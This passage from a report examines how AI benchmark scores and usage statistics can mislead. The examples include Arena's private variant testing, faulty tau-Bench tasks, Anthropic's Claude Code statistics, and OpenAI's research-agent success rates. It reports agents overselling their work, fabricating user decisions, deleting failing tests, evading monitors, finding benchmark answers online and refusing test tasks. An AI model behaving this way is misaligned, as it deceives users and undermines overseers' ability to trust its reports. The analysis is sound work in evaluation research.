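Arena added that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If a model had 3,000 votes before release and receives 3,000 afterwards, about half of the gain remains. But at the time, Arena published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. A launch-day score could therefore be based entirely on the votes that had led the developer to choose that variant, and launch day is when a high rank attracts the most attention.

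The operators also defended private testing. The Decoder quoted them as writing that if it helps developers build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing". They denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for and that they had tested nine variants for Cohere that year. Their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but they promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test several variants. A small laboratory reading the old policy might therefore not have realised that it could.

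Private testing also gives a developer more of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and that 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a language model, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

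Arena has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model. Every model that has been through private testing also gets a "preliminary" label until it receives enough new votes, though the rules do not specify how many. Arena originally proposed the label only for cases with more than ten variants.

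The rule on identical models directly addresses what Meta did, but the April 2026 rules still let a developer test several variants privately and withdraw one before its rating has settled. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time. The rules include neither measure, so the number of variants a developer tested to get a published score can remain secret.

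### Looking behind the score

Outsiders could see why voters had liked Meta's experimental version only because Arena released the answers as well as the score. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell et al., 2023) was an early call for developers to publish results item by item, so that others could see which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Item-by-item results are enough for many question-and-answer tests, but an agent may take thousands of steps on one task, and a pass or fail does not show how the agent reached that result.

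Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's score is not credible unless someone has examined the run logs, and that developers should release these logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. They say a score may misrepresent what the agent can do, fail to predict how useful it will be in practice, or hide dangerous behaviour.

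A benchmark score can overstate or understate what a system can do. Agents taking a cybersecurity test found the exact answers in online articles, and some coding agents on SWE-bench looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. In other tests, software faults lowered scores. Researchers raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing Python packages. A scoring error in HCAST, another test of agents, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

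Even an accurate score may not reflect how well an agent does real work. If agents mostly fail because they run out of time, a small gain in speed can raise the score a lot without much change in ability. A pop-up window on an ordinary website may also stop an agent that is good at research.

The number of mistakes an agent makes doesn't measure how dangerous they are. A coding agent fails a task whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes a whole branch of a project, but only the deletion does serious damage. In customer-service tests, agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

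### An airline test with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent can look up and change bookings, and has to follow the airline's written policy. The researchers examined 13 models on the test's 50 tasks. Their measure was pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task five times out of five. For a task on which an agent succeeded in c of n attempts, they estimated it as

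C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. They then averaged the result over all tasks. With exactly five attempts, a task counts as 1 if the agent succeeded every time and 0 otherwise.

The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. When they removed all 25, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The faulty tasks must therefore have averaged 1.6%, so agents almost never passed them reliably.

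Removing tasks that agents fail will raise any score, even if the tasks are merely difficult. This is a concern because the researchers started their search with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones did. But they checked each task by hand and identified a specific fault in each one they removed. After finishing, they found that a team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on their own list. The agreement makes it likely that most of the faults are real, although the exact figure of 40.0% depends on some disputed cases.

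The case study follows four principles. Researchers should first decide what they want to learn, because proving that a dangerous action occurred takes one clear example, while estimating how often it happens takes a reliable count. They should make sure the logs include everything relevant, such as the agent's full instructions. They should write down exact criteria for labelling behaviour and compare an automated reader's labels with those of people. Finally, they should check how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, since cheating that occurs only in failed runs, for example, has not raised the agent's score. Without an experiment, they should not claim that the behaviour caused the outcome.

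The logs also showed a weakness that was not apparent from the scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. This difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, though 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

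Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be needed with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents improve. Others argue that a success should count however the agent achieved it. That is reasonable if the same shortcut will be available in real work, but an agent that finds a benchmark's answers online can't do the same for a customer's unsolved problem. Some of the researchers work at organisations that make software for analysing logs, including the tool used in this study, so they have an interest in the practice spreading. The paper lists the faults in the airline tasks one by one, so readers can check them.

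### Refusals in the UK's security tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a serious fault when it examined its own logs. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes how the institute gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 logs. The newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. That standard is much easier to meet than pass^5, but it suits a security test because an attacker can often keep trying.

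One model, which the institute calls B4, had a group of unusually long logs in which 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted this apology as its answer, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B4 refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and the test recorded each of these as a failure.

A refusal and a lack of skill have different implications for security. If someone finds a way around B4's refusals, its true ability will matter, and the institute acknowledged that the test could not establish that ability. B4 might have scored much higher if it had attempted the tasks it refused. Other models gave up without openly refusing, by declaring a task impossible or giving the user instructions instead of doing the work.

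The institute started by reading a small selection of failed runs, then counted messages and searched for standard phrases. These simple methods were enough to reveal B4's refusals, but finding out how many more tasks the models would have solved with better prompts or tools would require running the tests again.

### What papers disclose about agent runs

Many published results lack even basic information about how the researchers ran the agent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit reported in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark, for what seemed to be the same model. The scores came from different harnesses, and it was still unclear which one to cite after an afternoon of reading.

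They examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks of single questions or short programs. An auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, depending on how fully the paper and its public code disclosed the information. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66.

| Field | What a developer would record | Eight agent papers | Four older papers |
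|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, tasks used, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, system prompt, tools, step limit, exact software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model name, settings, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |

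None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. AgentBench, which counted five types of outcome in each of its environments, scored highest, at 0.70. SWE-bench scored only 0.20, partly because it tested models directly and so had no harness to describe.

The additional harness field slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, because the papers scored higher on harnesses than on cost or failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that the field lowers the average.

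The scores are approximate, since one person assigned them in a single pass. The auditor also seems to have scored the cost field inconsistently, giving full marks to one older paper for reporting the computing used in training but none to SWE-bench for similar information. Giving the older paper no marks for cost would lower its group's average from 0.66 to about 0.59, which still leaves a clear gap. The audit covers only papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well developers report their own products' scores.

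Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that every published score come with a short, machine-readable file covering the five fields in a standard format. Their small add-ons for two open-source agents create the file automatically after each run. The file identifies the software environment by a digest, a code calculated from the environment's exact contents. A version label is less reliable because someone can later attach it to different software. The file must also include the date because a company may replace a model without changing its name.

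Such a file, filled in honestly, would have named Meta's experimental version. It would not have revealed the other 26 variants, because the format records the number of attempts per task but not how many models or settings the developer tried first. The accompanying software checks only that the entries are present and of the right type, so it would accept an impossible setting.

### The limits of log analysis

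Full logs contain much more than these files. Kirgis and colleagues report that by May 2026 the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench had begun releasing logs along with scores. Publishing logs does not ensure that anyone reads them, and reading them can be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to have a language model check 90 long logs for one type of statement. At that rate, the same check on all 6,390 logs would cost about £2,100, though shorter logs would cost less. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is still cheaper than running more tests, because the agent must process its growing record at every step, while a reader needs to go through it only a few times.

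Automated readers also make mistakes. On the airline test, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, but the researchers' manual check confirmed only 23 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were confirmed. Both models caught more than 90% of the tasks that people had judged faulty, so they were useful for drawing up a list to check. Deleting every flagged task without checking would have removed 12 sound tasks using GPT-5's list and 9 using Claude's.

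*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes other common errors. An automated reader may start doing the agent's task instead of grading it, report something that is not in the log, or overlook details in the middle of a long log. Some models also favour outputs from themselves or similar models. Simple searches for words such as "sorry" avoid these problems but miss refusals that are worded differently. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the reader cite the relevant passage and comparing its answers with labels from people who have not seen them. They also advise checking a sample of logs in which the reader found nothing, because what it missed would otherwise go unnoticed.

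Publishing logs can spoil the test. The log of a successful run usually contains a solution, which later agents may find online or learn in training. The UK AI Security Institute keeps its cybersecurity tasks private and withheld the exact wording of its instructions to the agent in case publishing them affected future tests. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details or giving only independent evaluators access to the full logs. If access is restricted, everyone else has to trust the evaluators the developer lets in. Logs of real customer sessions also raise privacy problems.

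## Anthropic's statistics on how people use its agents

Anthropic uses a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to publish findings from its customers' sessions without releasing the logs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI models read private conversations, label and group them, and pass only summaries of the larger groups to the company's analysts.

### How Clio works

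Suppose Anthropic wants to know what people ask Claude to do. Clio works through a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a set question, such as what task the user wanted done. Anthropic instructs it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups. It puts each answer in the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups settle.
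3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Analysts see what is left, arranged in broader categories.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it identified the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic. It is weaker evidence that Clio can make harder judgements, such as whether a person was supervising an agent, which may not be apparent from the text.

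The privacy protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. However, outside auditors working for Anthropic could not identify any users in a 2026 pilot.

Discarding small groups protects privacy but hides rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum group size and can trace results to individual accounts, so the company can see more than it publishes.

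Clio can still count rare events if staff use it to answer a specific question. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of them, or about five conversations. The result is good evidence that such requests are rare, but it is a poor estimate of their exact rate, because a model that wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 50,000 could produce the same figure with no real violations.

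### One turn in a thousand

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software. The API calls came from thousands of customers with more varied uses, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions.

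Anthropic measured the length of each Claude Code turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Anthropic's headline trend was that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same.

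Anthropic gave a sensible reason for looking at the longest turns, which is that they reveal the most ambitious uses of Claude Code and suggest where autonomy is heading. The 99.9th percentile supports the claim that some people already let Claude work alone for three-quarters of an hour, but it is a poor guide to typical use. Anthropic also gave the median in the main text and other percentiles in an appendix, so readers could see how unusual the long turns were. If it had published only the 99.9th percentile, readers might have thought that customers in general were giving agents much more freedom, even though the number was accurate.

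The trend also depends on the dates chosen. The 99.9th percentile had declined somewhat since mid-January, a month before Anthropic published the study. The company disclosed this in the main text but included only the rise in its opening summary. It suggested that the decline occurred because the number of users had doubled between January and mid-February and because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

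A change in who uses the product can move the 99.9th percentile even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose that 1% of heavy users' turns last more than 45 minutes and that other people's turns never do. If heavy users account for 5% of all turns, the share of turns longer than 45 minutes is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000,

and the 99.9th percentile is below 45 minutes. If heavy users' share of turns doubles to 10%, one turn in 1,000 is that long, and the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes. If many new customers then join and the heavy users' share falls back to 5%, the percentile falls too. The median might hardly move throughout.

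Anthropic noted that turn length rose smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It thought users were probably learning to trust Claude and giving it harder tasks, and that the product was improving. A gradual increase in the share of heavy users would also produce a smooth rise. Anthropic called turn length "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". It also depends on speed, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

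Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. For comparison, it cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison can't show how much autonomy is going unused because, as Anthropic pointed out, the two figures measure different things. If Claude did five hours of human work in 20 minutes, Anthropic's statistics would record a 20-minute turn.

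Figures on how Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code are more relevant. From August to December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The main text does not give the success rates themselves, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. OpenAI has since published success rates for agents in its own research.

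### Experience and supervision

Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

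The data on approvals cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. If so, growing trust explains only part of the rise from 20% to 40%. Anthropic could measure that part by following the same users from their first session to their 750th.

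### Labels that staff could not check

Turn lengths come from recorded times, but most of the results for API calls are Claude's estimates, based on the text around each action. Claude estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, but privacy restrictions prevented staff from inspecting the underlying customer records. The company listed this among the study's limitations.

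The 73% estimate of human involvement is probably too high. In Anthropic's tests of the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, an agent may be moderating a message written by a person who isn't directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It also notes that they can miss some involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, outside the records Anthropic can see.

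Labelling errors have a larger relative effect on the 0.8% because irreversible actions are rare. Let t be the true share of irreversible actions, s the share of those that Claude recognises, and f the share of reversible actions that it wrongly labels irreversible. The reported share is then

ts + (1 − t)f

If Claude recognises only half of the irreversible actions and raises no false alarms, a reported 0.8% means a true rate of 1.6%. If it recognises all of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the true rate is about 0.3%. Though small, a 0.8% share of this sample is about 8,000 actions.

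Counting individual calls gives more weight to agents that take many steps. An agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that books a restaurant table with a single call. Anthropic acknowledged that this method overrepresents software engineering, which made up nearly half of the calls. Many file edits are easy to undo, so it may also make agents' actions look more reversible than they would if each task counted once.

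Claude also scored each action's risk from 1 to 10. Anthropic published average scores for groups of similar actions and left out groups with too few calls or customers. One group, with an average risk of 6.0, involved hiding code inside ordinary software to steal access keys. Anthropic suspected that many of these cases were security tests, but could not confirm this. A group's average may hide a few very risky actions among mostly harmless ones, and a dangerous use by only two or three customers may not appear at all.

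### Success rates in the follow-up

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) added estimates of how often sessions succeed. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude judged whether each user had achieved what they wanted. To count as a verified success, a session also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task or explicit confirmation from the user.

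Users whom Claude rated as novices at their task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Counting partial successes raises these figures to 77% for novices and 91–92% for the others.

No researcher read individual transcripts. The study excluded automated runs and some other uses, which together make up a substantial share of Claude Code activity. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

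### A comparison with public sessions

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's private records, but they can compare its statistics with public ones. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects on GitHub. The developers had chosen to install a tool from the company Entire that saves each session alongside the code. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and the comparison below uses only those sessions.

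| Measure | Anthropic's February study | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes in early January | 55 minutes |
| User interrupts Claude | 5% to 9% of turns, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |
| Claude stops to ask a question | More often than users interrupt | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |
| User objects after Claude has finished | Not reported | About 46% of prompts |

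In both sources, most turns are short and a few are very long. Anthropic reported that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and presented this as a form of oversight, but in SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude more often than it asked. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted uses of one question tool, while Anthropic may have counted questions more broadly.

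The last row of the table suggests that counting only interruptions greatly understates how often users are dissatisfied. Many people let Claude finish and then write that the result is wrong or that they wanted something else.

SWE-chat also has selection problems. The developers in the dataset are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. If a developer throws away everything an agent did, the session may never be saved. A language model gave the sessions in the collection an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero.

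### False reports of success

Public logs also let outsiders investigate questions that a developer has not. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Somewhat more than half came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for overselling, in which an agent gives the user a falsely favourable picture of its work, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a test or review of its work without permission.

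A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions using detailed written criteria. To check for overselling, it collected the agent's claims, such as "all tests pass", looked for evidence in the log, and decided whether a user who read only the agent's messages would be misled. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code. While developing the criteria, the researchers spot-checked severe cases themselves and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against them.

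| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Transluce summarises the result as severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions, but that figure applies only to SWE-chat. The rate across both collections is about 1%.

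In one severe case, a user ran a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask for the user's decisions. The question tool malfunctioned and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen choices and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page. The user could check that claim at a glance, so the 34.7% includes many statements that did little harm.

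The rates in the two collections differed widely, so 2% is not a general rate for coding agents. The people, tasks and models all differed, and Transluce did not test which of these caused the gap. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules for agents to break. The judge could also miss real cases or flag false ones. It did not have the full code, and it had particular trouble with agents that misled users by leaving something out.

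Transluce makes log-analysis software, so it has an interest in the result. But it published its criteria and linked to the transcripts, so readers can check the cases, which they can't do with Anthropic's studies.

### Why usage statistics miss false reports

In another of Transluce's examples, an agent that was updating tests removed one that was failing, then told the user that it had converted the tests. In Anthropic's February statistics, a session like this would add a few turns of ordinary length, perhaps with automatic approval and no interruption. A user who believes a false report has no reason to interrupt, so a session in which the agent deceives the user can look as if it went well.

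Anthropic's June study might have caught false reports, since Claude read the whole transcript. But the study counted passing tests as firm evidence of success, and tests can pass because an agent has deleted the one that failed. Grouping sessions by task, as Clio usually does, would not help much either, because false reports occur in many kinds of work and would be scattered across the groups.

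These cases are common enough for Anthropic to count. If 1.8% of the 400,000 sessions in the June study contained severe overselling, that would be about 7,200 sessions. Anthropic could have Claude apply Transluce's criteria to Anthropic's sessions and publish only the total, much as it counted requests that broke its election rules. This would protect privacy better than releasing the logs, although outsiders would still have to trust Claude's labels.

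Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams designed their own studies of Claude usage, each using about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford and Oxford teams studied Claude's consumer app, while METR studied Claude Code. Anthropic ran the analyses, reviewed every group summary before sharing it, and later released the aggregate data publicly. The researchers drew their own conclusions, but they could not read the transcripts to check whether Claude had labelled them correctly.

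## OpenAI's figures on agents in its own research

Anthropic disclosed that Claude's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks had doubled, but did not give the rate. OpenAI has published success rates for the coding agents that its own researchers use, in two reports titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", appeared on 6 September, and the second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November.

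In the September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported the main November figures.

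| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday | 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day |
| Median use per researcher | More than $600 a day | $2,400 a day |
| Use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 a day | $23,000 a day |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | Success rates generally rising | 46% completed unaided in October, 23% in March |
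| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | Over half of successes involved at least one intervention | 35% completed unaided in October, 13% in March |
| Success by kind of task | No figures in the text | 79% unaided for monitoring training runs, 25% for writing code that serves models to users |

### Running time and spending

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures only how long the agents ran. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts it to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, which is possible because many agents run at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. But six hours spent on an approach that fails add as much to the figure as six hours spent on one that succeeds.

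An average of 3.1 may not describe a typical researcher either. If nine of ten researchers each ran one agent-workday a day and the other ran 22, the average would be 3.1. OpenAI's spending figures suggest a gap of this kind, since in August a researcher at the 90th percentile used nearly 12 times as much as the median researcher.

OpenAI valued this use at the prices it charges outside customers, so the dollar figures are not its own costs. The median dollar figure rose about fourfold between mid-August and October, which is consistent with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said part of the increase could come from a shift to more expensive models or from changes in how the models and their harnesses behave. If researchers switched to a model that cost twice as much per token, the figure could double even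 if the agents did no more work.

OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter. In August, the number reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power by then, which also lets people run more experiments. OpenAI acknowledged that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as the activities it measured, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

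### How OpenAI measured success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out cases with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, which compared March with October, so success figures from the two reports can't be reliably combined.

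The hours in these task groups are OpenAI's estimates of how long people would need. Kahn wrote of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but an agent might finish such a task in minutes. If OpenAI overestimated the human times, it would have placed easier tasks in the two-to-four-hour group, and the success rate for that group would look better than it should.

Another misreading is to count every task that agents did not complete unaided as a failure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) states that agents "fail 75%" of serving-code tasks because they completed 25% unaided, but some of the other tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Agents completed 35% of tasks of that length unaided in October, so if the same share of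 successes still involved intervention, their total success rate would have been above 70%. The actual rate may be lower, because agents may have needed less help by then. The September report also did not distinguish a brief correction from an hour spent rescuing a failed attempt.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make the success rate too high or too low. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, with 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases. OpenAI's method would divide 40 by 80 and report 50%. If all the unclear cases were really failures, the true rate would be 40%, and if they were all successes, it would be 60%. In general, if r is the reported rate and u is the share of unclear cases, the true rate lies between

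r(1 − u) and r(1 − u) + u.

The September report does not give the share of cases that were unclear. But if OpenAI excluded unclear cases in November too, the rise from 23% to 46% is fairly secure. As long as fewer than about 19% of cases were unclear in each month, the lowest possible rate for October is higher than the highest possible rate for March. The October rate itself is less certain. If 18% of cases were unclear, it could be anywhere from about 38% to 56%.

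The unclear cases probably differ from the ones that were counted. A researcher who gives up on an agent and does the work by hand may leave no clear outcome, so many of the excluded cases could be failures. Excluding them also favours work with a definite result, such as a program that runs, over open-ended research. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. A success rate based on tasks with clear outcomes could easily fail to reflect that weakness.

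OpenAI had good reason to drop small groups, because their success rates are imprecise. Even with 50 sessions, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But OpenAI also required 50 different users, so the chart would omit a specialised task even if 40 researchers delegated it every day.

The classifier can make mistakes too, especially if an agent gives a falsely favourable account of its work, as agents did in many of the sessions that Transluce studied. If the classifier accepted 10% of failures as successes and recognised every real success, a true rate of 40% would appear as 46%:

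0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46

The same error would make a true March rate of about 14% appear as 23%. If the error stayed constant, it would inflate both figures but would not create the upward trend. OpenAI's September report does not give the classifier's error rate.

### What researchers chose to delegate

Like Cognition's merge rate for Devin, OpenAI's success rate depends on which tasks people choose to delegate. OpenAI cautioned in November that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not measure improvements in the agents alone.

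Agents succeed much more often at some kinds of work than others, so a change in the mix of tasks can shift the overall success rate. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 30% to 50% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 52% with the same agents. Monitoring did grow notably between January and August, according to OpenAI's breakdown of the tokens its agents used.

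OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. If the tasks within each time group became harder, that would lower the success rate, so the agents may have improved by more than the rates suggest. But researchers may also have learned to write clearer instructions, which would raise the rate without any change in the agents. OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so at least part of the rise is very likely real improvement, but outsiders can't work out how much.

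OpenAI could remove some of this uncertainty by holding the mix of tasks constant. It would calculate

Σ w × r

over all kinds of task, where w is the share of March's tasks that were of a given kind and r is October's success rate for that kind. In the example above, this adjusted rate would stay at 41%, correctly showing that the agents had not changed. The adjustment can't correct for changes within a kind of task, such as researchers delegating only the simplest serving code. A better test would be to save a sample of March's tasks, with the code as it stood then, and give them to October's agents. OpenAI could publish the result without releasing any of the code.

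### A goal that OpenAI set and graded itself

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the September 2026 deadline for a research intern, according to Jungco. OpenAI then defined "research intern", chose the measurements and announced that it had succeeded. Kahn noted that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

The definition of a research intern makes the claim hard to check. It includes tasks that would take a person a few days, but does not specify how often the system has to succeed at them. An employer would expect an intern to finish such tasks fairly regularly. The text of the September report discusses success only on tasks of up to eight hours. The definition also allows human direction, so the frequent interventions do not contradict it.

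OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has an interest in reporting good results. But it published unflattering figures, such as the 25% success rate, and called its measurements preliminary. It said it hoped to "encourage a norm of public disclosure", keep the public informed and bring about common standards for measuring such progress. It wants the law to require AI companies to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help. It repeated a call for such disclosure in November.

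The lack of shared standards already makes companies' figures hard to compare. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the company weights tasks by how long they would take a human. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks that agents completed unaided. A company that delegated only two small tasks, one of which was completed unaided, would score 50% on OpenAI's measure even if agents did almost none of its research.

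METR has assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, but readers still get the judgement of outsiders who saw it.

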